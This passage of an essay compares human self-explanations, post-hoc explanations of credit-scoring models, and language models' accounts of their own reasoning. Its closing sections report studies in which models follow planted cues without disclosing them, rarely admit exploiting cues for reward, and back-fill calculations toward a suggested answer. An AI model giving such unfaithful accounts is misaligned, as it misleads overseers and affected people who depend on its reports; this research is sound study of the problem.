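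In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". When they later had to name a detergent, those who had studied this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

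People also get the direction of an influence wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and rigid and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group insisted that their dislike of the accent had made them dislike the man, when their dislike of the man had made them dislike the accent.

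Besides overlooking influences, people sometimes report ones that don't appear to have affected them. In one study, students watched a documentary while a power saw was running in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who report their reasons are mostly judging which causes seem plausible. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. If so, an outsider who shares his ideas about parties should explain his enjoyment about as well as he can.

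Nisbett tested this prediction with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five items: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four respects and said how each item had affected each rating. The researchers measured each item's actual effect by comparing ratings made with and without it. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such items would affect someone's judgement.

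| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. The readers knew what had affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate. For the other judgements, the readers' reports had little or no correlation with the actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses were no better. It is common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent, but not what makes a person seem flexible.

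These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. The correlations compare group averages for only five items, so they can't show whether any one reader knew what had swayed her. An influence on the group may also have made no difference to a given person. If the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, then roughly half of the students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been their true reason. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results show that such errors happen, but not how common they are in ordinary life.

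### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can identify individuals whose explanations are false, which the stocking experiment can't do. The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

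Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. The figure rises to no more than 26% if it includes cases where participants said afterwards that they had noticed something. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

Participants who missed a swap then explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones for real choices. Some were certainly false, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Other participants described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn, so participants sometimes still gave their real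 reason.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that people noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let shoppers taste jam and smell tea, then secretly switched the samples. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. A later paper, *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, reports that the effect persists when researchers account for participants' attention and engagement.

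The true and false explanations in the experiment looked so similar that it shows a supervisor can't judge whether a loan officer's explanation is faithful by how confident or detailed it sounds. Johansson and colleagues also raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because it misled participants about what they chose. A participant who trusts the experimenter can reasonably look at the face in her hand and say what is nice about it. Without the trick, she might have remembered correctly.

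### Asking in time, and asking the right question

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that much of the inaccuracy in people's reports comes from how researchers ask for them. On their model, people can report what they paid attention to if it is still in short-term memory or they can recall it. They can't report what they never attended to, and if asked about it, they will infer an answer. The best methods are therefore to have people think aloud as they work or to ask them immediately afterwards what they remember about a specific decision.

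Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did neither. In one, the experimenter told participants that they had tolerated more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" That question prompts people to theorize, and it isn't clear that participants should have consulted their memories. They could not have remembered the answer anyway, because the researchers were comparing them with another group, and the participants had never made that comparison themselves.

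People can explain their decisions very accurately when studied with better methods. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which participants sorted cards and gave a reason each time. The reason fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. An earlier card-sorting experiment had seemed to show the opposite, because people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time. The psychologists Dulany and O'Connell traced the gap to lucky guesses. There were two piles, so someone who knew the answer on 44% of trials and guessed on the other 56% would get half of those guesses right and score 72%. That 44% is close to the share of correct rules. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people placed the card differently from how they had said they would on 11 of 34,408 trials.

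Sorting cards by a rule is easier to explain than judging whether a stranger will repay a loan. Ericsson and Simon also found that people report a process less fully once repetition has made it automatic. A loan officer who has read thousands of files may therefore be worse at explaining a refusal than a trainee who still goes through the criteria one by one.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish leaving something out from getting it wrong, and describe how an omission can turn into an error. A boy in an experiment had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win a game. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he came up with a wrong description. A rule that requires officers to give a reason and never lets them answer "I'm not sure" could have the same effect.

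### Which factors counted, and how much

A person may know which factors she considered without knowing how much each one counted. Researchers have studied this in clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares. They recorded a series of judgements, fitted a formula like the invented lender's to them, and compared its weights with the ones the professionals said they used. According to a review that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. Almost all also found some agreement, but Nisbett and Wilson admit that they found almost no other evidence of accuracy. They suspect that the professionals were reciting rules from their training and could have given the same weights before seeing any cases.

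Even if that is right, the recited rules were partly true, which is what matters to the person affected by the decision. An officer may believe that missed payments weighed most with her when heavy credit use actually did. Her explanation is inaccurate, but it names two figures the applicant can check. If she leaves out that she disliked the applicant's accent, the applicant cannot know there is anything to dispute.

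Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar point about researchers who use language models to explain human choices. An account may make claims about which information someone used, what rule she followed or how strongly she disliked losses, and each claim needs its own evidence. Wang also asks whether a storyteller who knew only the outcome could have written an equally plausible account, a comparison much like the one Nisbett and Bellows made with their outsiders.

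*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the stocking shoppers with a different distinction. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. On this view, a shopper could report accurately that she had compared the stockings and found one pair better, even though its position made it seem better to her. This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help an applicant. If the accent made the officer judge the missed payments more harshly, he may report his thoughts accurately and still omit what made the difference.

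### Parole before and after lunch

Judges have legal training and make decisions with much more at stake than shoppers do, but in one study their rulings still varied with the timing of food breaks. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on parole boards, mostly on requests for release. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. This pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the gravity of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and the availability of a rehabilitation programme.

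Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing parole. The board members they surveyed were unaware of any effect from the order of cases. If there was one, the judges' own accounts of their rulings would have left out something that helped keep people in prison.

However, the size of the effect is doubtful. The comparison is fair only if the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. Danziger and colleagues thought the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persisted when they took legal representation into account. But as Glöckner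 (2016) observes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they didn't report whether the decline was still as steep.

Glöckner also found that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve if she won't start a case she can't finish before lunch. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Out of 100 cases, 36 would normally succeed. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain before lunch, about 4 of those 36 (12%) are short enough to hear, compared with about 29 of the 64 that would fail (46%). So around 13% of the cases she could still hear would succeed, although she applies the same standard all day. She hears the longer cases after the break, which raises the success rate then.

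This explanation assumes that judges can roughly tell how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details in advance. When Glöckner removed the assumption, the simulated drop shrank to roughly 15%. Still, the idea that making decisions exhausts people has held up poorly when tested. Glöckner cites a joint replication by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, that found practically no effect of mental depletion. Economists have since found a similar but weaker pattern in early-release decisions, so the order of cases may have some influence.

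The board members who knew of no such effect may therefore have been largely right. Even if they were wrong, they could hardly have discovered this by introspection, because the pattern is visible only when someone compares hundreds of rulings.

### When to believe a stated reason

All this evidence concerns honest mistakes more than lies. Nisbett and Wilson chose tasks in which participants had little to gain from lying, though they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Shame is a more likely motive for lying in experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. Their participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. But people who only read about the experiments also predicted that the number of witnesses would have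 no effect, which suggests that many of the denials were sincere.

A penalty for giving false reasons might deter an officer who hides his dislike of an accent, but it can't help an officer report a dislike he doesn't know he has.

Nisbett and Wilson never held that self-explanations are always wrong, and Ericsson and Simon found their own account of when to trust them consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's. People tend to explain their decisions correctly when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible causes. Explicit rules help, and so does regular feedback on whether people are following them. People do worse when time has passed, or when the influence was the order of cases, the surroundings, someone's posture or tone of voice, or something that didn't happen.

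A loan officer who works from a written credit policy and notes her reasons while reading the file meets most of the conditions that favour an accurate explanation. If she writes that two missed payments counted against the applicant, they probably did. But her explanation is much weaker evidence that nothing else counted, particularly if she met the applicant in person.

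## Explanations computed for scoring models

A lender can rerun a scoring model with one fact changed as often as it likes, which it can't do with a loan officer's decision. For example, it can resubmit a file with one missed payment instead of two and see how far the score moves. Several methods use trials like this to calculate reasons for a model's output. These explanations are called post-hoc because they start from a finished model and a decision it has already made. A lender doesn't need them if it chooses a model that people can read directly.

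### Models that people can read

The invented lender's formula is a logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring. Banks often use it as a scorecard, which gives points for each range of credit use or number of missed payments and adds them up. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls such models interpretable because someone with the right training can follow how they turn a file into a score.

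Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using only readable models where the stakes are high. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so a separate explanation will be wrong about some people. Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as income and missed payments.

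Some later evidence supports this. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on diabetes data. The two performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions. But the result doesn't show how a scorecard would compare with a model like PRAGMA, which learned from 24 billion events.

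*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows how a scorecard could lose accuracy. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records in which a short credit history raised the risk of default for people who used little of their credit limit, but lowered it for everyone else. Scorecards traditionally rate a credit history by how common its length is among all defaulters, regardless of how much of their limit they use. Where the length of the history mattered, that rating correctly indicated whether it raised or lowered the risk in only 28% of cases. Sudjianto and Burakov built this pattern into the data, so the figure doesn't show how common such patterns are in real lending. A lender that knows of such a pattern can add it to a scorecard as an extra term, but a complex model can find it without an analyst having to think of it.

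### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one output of a complex model by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs for similar inputs. As Patel (2026) describes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the software generates many files that resemble the applicant's (5,000 in Patel's tests) and runs the complex model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, counting the files closest to the applicant's most heavily, and the formula's weights serve as the explanation.

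We can estimate LIME's weights for the invented refusal. Near the applicant's estimated chance of 0.525, a small increase in the score raises the chance by about a quarter as much. If the made-up files stay close to the real one, the weights would therefore be about −0.20 for each missed payment, +0.012 for each extra thousand euros of income and −0.0075 for each percentage point of credit use.

These weights describe the formula correctly, but they don't show the main reason, because a missed payment and a thousand euros are not comparable units. The version Patel tested puts the inputs on a common scale by measuring each against its spread in the training data. If past applicants' incomes varied widely, income ranks higher as a reason, although nothing about this applicant has changed.

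LIME's weights also describe how sensitive the output is to each input, which is different from what counted against the applicant. If LIME explained the lender's score instead of the estimated chance, it would report −0.8 per missed payment for everyone, including people who had never missed one.

### Dividing up a difference in score

Shapley attribution explains why one applicant's score differs from someone else's. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint gain among several players. To apply it to a model, we choose a baseline applicant, replace the baseline's figures with the refused applicant's one at a time, and note how much each replacement changes the score. The change may depend on which figures we have already replaced, so we repeat this for every possible order and take the average for each input. As a formula, the contribution φⱼ of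 input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't include j. The group contains |S| inputs, and v(S) is the score when those inputs have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists four properties in favor of this rule. The contributions add up to the whole difference, an input that never affects the score gets zero, and inputs with identical effects get equal contributions. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models. No other rule has all four properties. SHAP, the best-known software for computing these contributions,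 usually averages over many background records instead of using a single baseline.

In a linear formula, replacing an input changes the score by the same amount whatever the order. The contribution is then simply

weight × (value − baseline value)

The refused applicant has an income of 30,000 euros, two missed payments and 60% of the credit limit drawn, which gives a score of 0.1. The table shows the contributions against two baselines, both people the lender would approve.

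| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Credit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, none missed, 30% drawn | 3.1 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| 60,000 euros, one missed, 50% drawn | 2.7 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

In each row, the contributions add up to the difference between the baseline's score and the applicant's. The formula and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the main reason for the refusal is missed payments in the first and income in the second.

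### What "principal reasons" leaves open

Both rows are correct, so a lender could truthfully tell the applicant that the main problem was missed payments, using the first row, or income, using the second. Listing the formula's terms gives a third answer, with credit use first at −1.8, because it compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no missed payments and an unused credit limit. A duty to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, such as the one US lenders have, is therefore incomplete until someone chooses the comparison.

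In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley attribution to meet this duty. They prescribed no baseline but considered several, including an applicant with middling figures and the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant. The latter might be hard to explain to customers because it differs from person to person.

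*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the approval threshold. The lender has to explain why it refused the application instead of approving it, and the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. The rule is sensible because it excludes comparisons with ideal customers, but it leaves open which borderline applicant to use. Someone with an income of 35,000 euros, one missed payment and 65% credit use scores 1.0 and narrowly passes. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's main problem is missed payments (−0.8). Someone with an income of 45,000 euros, two missed payments and 55% credit use also scores 1.0, but in that comparison the main problem is income (−0.75) and missed payments contribute nothing.

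Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this happens in their simulation. They compared refused applicants with two sets of people who had only just passed, one drawn at random and one chosen for its similarity to the applicant. The main reason for refusal changed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants. In one example, chosen because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the credit limit. Nearly half of the random set had never paid late, so the overdue account was the main reason in that comparison. Everyone in the similar set had paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so the main reason became credit use. Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the model with the true risks built into the simulation, the main reason changed for only about 7% of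 applicants.

In complex models, inputs can also act jointly. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley attribution splits the joint effect equally, giving each input 2, so a letter that gives two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. However, correcting either of the joint inputs would lower the score by the full 4. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

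Ranking each input by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem but create another. If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the letter would name neither.

Lawmakers could settle these questions by convention, or they could require lenders to state the comparison. An applicant can understand "Compared with people we only just approved, your income was low", and a supervisor can check it. Górski would still object that such a statement reports what moved the score without giving a legal justification for the refusal.

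### Methods that disagree

Lenders also have to choose an explanation method, and different methods often give different reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

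Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They trained a neural network on COMPAS data with seven features and looked at how each method ranked those features for each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP shared only six of their ten most important features.

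Some disagreement is expected, because LIME measures sensitivity and SHAP measures a difference from a baseline. The disagreement would do little harm if users knew which measure they needed. Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

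Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation cites and measures how much of the score remains, while another removes those inputs and measures how far the score falls.

Suppose a model adds 4 points of risk if either of two credit bureaus reports a default, and 3 points for missed payments. An applicant with missed payments and a default reported by both bureaus has 7 points. Citing the first bureau's report does better on the first test, because that report alone gives 4 points and the missed payments alone give 3. But it fails the second test, because removing that report leaves the total at 7 while the other bureau's report remains, whereas removing the missed payments lowers it to 4. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to choose a test according to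 what they want to learn from the explanation.

### The same method, run again

Each additional input doubles the number of combinations in an exact Shapley calculation. The lender's three inputs require 8 runs of the model for each baseline, but 20 inputs would require more than a million. SHAP therefore often estimates the contributions from random samples, and the results vary from run to run.

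*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the German credit data. In one run, the three main reasons for a refusal were the loan amount, the applicant's existing credit and the loan's length. In another run, with the same model and the same file, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Such changes occurred even for predictions made with high confidence.

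Researchers have partly fixed this weakness. Hwang and colleagues found that a newer sampling method, "compress then explain", could make the contributions vary less in size, but their ranking remained about as unstable as with ordinary random sampling. Clustering the background records gave steadier results, but these could differ sharply from the results for the full data.

Exact calculation removes the sampling error, and Sudjianto and Burakov make it practical by sorting all the credit inputs into six groups, so that it takes 64 model runs per baseline. Grouping also avoids testing the model on impossible files, such as one whose balance and credit limit contradict the percentage of credit used. But the result can show only that "revolving credit" counted against the applicant, not whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

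LIME varies even more than SHAP from one run to the next, and was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent at the settings Patel used.

Small changes to the input can also alter an explanation. Patel took a model that predicts income from census data and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The model's answer changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for between 45% and 94% of them, depending on the bands, the answer stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age changed by more than rerunning the software would normally cause. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. So if a letter explained the decision, such a change would mostly leave its list of main reasons intact but would alter any exact percentages it gave.

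The ranking also changes for some people. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age contributed to the model's output until the researchers grouped ages into bands, which made its contribution negligible. As Patel notes, the researchers warned that someone could exploit this sensitivity to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

Retraining a model can also change the explanations computed for it. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models that predict credit card defaults. The customer's credit limit was the most important feature in 96 models and the second most important in the other four, but features in the middle of the ranking often changed places. Different types of model may agree less. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which is about how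 goods are shipped, two models' lists of the five most important features shared about three on average. Both studies ranked features across a whole dataset, so they don't show how often the reasons for an individual refusal would change.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

The lender usually chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the baseline. Bordt and colleagues argue that this control matters little when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own system. It matters a great deal when an applicant may challenge a loan refusal, because the lender then has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

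A company has considerable choice in how it explains a scoring model's output. Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's output for the same person. In an example with invented data, changing only the comparison group moved almost the entire contribution from one feature to another. The linear model and the random forest trained on the diabetes data could agree about a patient and still have different explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for another outcome, leave a similar choice. A company can therefore pick whichever defensible explanation suits it best without falsifying anything, and outsiders will find it hard to show that another would have been more correct.

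A plausible explanation also does not show that the model is any good. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, where it reached 96% accuracy, and again on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two versions were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The example of the invented lender shows that a decision made with a simple formula may not have a single main reason either. But an applicant who has the formula can redo the calculation with another baseline and see what a letter citing missed payments left out. This seems a stronger argument for readable models than the hope that each decision has just one explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this.

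A regulator could limit the lender's choice by fixing the method, settings and baseline in advance for all applicants. The lender could no longer pick a convenient explanation for each refusal, but it would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues think examiners who read the code could catch some deliberate tampering, but they see no clear way for an examiner to object when a company has several equally accurate models and uses the one whose explanations it likes best.

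They advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard likewise hold that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. This is good advice for a supervisor with the necessary access and staff, but a refused applicant normally has neither and has to rely on the letter.

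## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A lender could also give the loan file to a language model and let it decide and write the letter. If the applicant asked why, the model might answer that two missed payments and heavy credit use pointed to a high risk of default. Nobody has to choose a baseline or interpret a weight, and the applicant can ask follow-up questions. A loan officer would give much the same explanation, and in either case there is doubt about whether the explanation is true.

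Readers can judge from the letter alone whether its explanation is plausible, but to judge whether it is faithful, meaning true to what produced the decision, someone has to compare the letter with the model's behavior or internal workings. Language models are good at writing plausible explanations because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many accounts of why somebody refused something. A model could therefore write a sensible letter about missed payments whatever had led to the refusal.

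Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model uses this text as it continues writing, so the reasoning can help produce the answer and isn't necessarily a post-hoc explanation. But it can still leave out a factor that decided the answer.

### Planting a cue

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask again with an added cue that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The result is a simple ratio:

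faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. In one version, they showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A themselves, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they argued for that answer in detail. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings did something similar, but researchers can rerun a model on the same question without the cue.

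The test can catch an omission, but it can't certify an explanation. Reasoning that mentions the cue may still be wrong about everything else.

### What reasoning models leave out

Turpin and colleagues tested models that gave fairly short explanations. Developers have since built reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length because they are rewarded for correct answers. Researchers at Anthropic tested two of these in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length isn't a good sign. When further training taught models to exploit cues for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

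Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate varied with the kind of cue and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with little relation to model size.

| Cue in favour of the wrong answer | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
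|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged cues most often when the cues looked like cheating. The gap was even larger in a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, cited by Young, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The higher rates may not apply to lending, because nothing in a loan file marks a postcode as an improper influence.

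Young obtained 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name, and attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The 69.7% figure therefore shouldn't be read as progress since 2025. The rate also depends on the method of counting, even when the responses are identical. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor cue, the rate was 53.9% with Sonnet and 97.3% with the second procedure. The keyword rules counted any mention of what the professor believed, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on it. These rates are useful for comparing cues and models, but they don't give the probability that a particular explanation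 is complete.

Applicants would normally see only the final answer, such as a refusal letter, which leaves out even more than the reasoning does. Using a rough keyword count, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A reviewer who wants to know what the model considered should therefore ask for the reasoning as well.

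A real loan file also contains more than one question and one hint. An AI assistant might search bank statements, emails and a colleague's notes before it recommends anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how information reaches the model. They asked 15 models for views on contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's own opinions, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. Some of this evidence stated the opinion outright, and some, such as emails or browsing history, left the model to infer it.

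Merely mentioning the user's opinion did not count as disclosure. The reasoning had to record a decision to fit the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the opinion came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. For oversight, the most telling figure is how often an opinion shapes an answer without any record:

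unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of all answers follow the cue, roughly as in the study, and the reasoning records that decision in 80% of those cases, then 10% of all answers contain an unrecorded influence. If the reasoning records it in only 20% of those cases, the share rises to 40%. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points. The study was about opinions rather than credit, but an accent or a district would typically reach a model in the same indirect way, through a call transcript or an address.

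### Comparing the account with the computation

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation and compare it with the model's description of its method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

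That error is fairly harmless, like a loan officer's ignorance of how her brain adds. In another, more worrying example, they gave the model a trigonometry problem too hard for it to calculate and suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate figure that would produce it, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. Someone who read the working would have thought the model had checked the suggestion.

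Written reasoning can also contain mistakes that don't affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that make an error in one step and still reach the right answer without noting a correction, even though following the written steps would lead to a different answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that probed models' internal activity and found that they had sometimes settled on an answer early and then continued to write reasoning.

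A model's written reasoning can still affect its answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer changes, the reasoning was helping to produce it. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links this variation to task difficulty. The same paper summarises earlier work as finding that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though far from perfect.

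### Whether a model can observe itself

Models might describe their own workings better if asked in the right way. Introspection would require information that outsiders lack, and researchers have looked for it by comparing models' reports about themselves with other models' reports about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the results and calls them mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found signs that it had information a second model could not get from a record of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements reflected the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

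*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct test called concept injection. The experimenters identify the internal activity that goes with a concept, add it while the model is working on something unrelated, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials, the model names the concept. For example, after the experimenters injected the activity for text in capital letters, a model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

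What a model reports about itself can depend heavily on how experimenters ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), experimenters injected a concept into a model while it processed one text and later asked the model about the injection. With a plain question, the probability that the model would answer "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the experimenters added an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and stayed below 1% without one. So the model had some information about its earlier state that the plain question did not bring out. Ericsson and Simon made a similar point about people.

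So far, these experiments offer little help to a refused applicant. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* cautions that models encounter nothing like injection in ordinary use. A model's report of an inserted concept is also much easier to verify than its report of which of several figures led to a refusal, and nobody has shown that accuracy in the first kind of report carries over to the second.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

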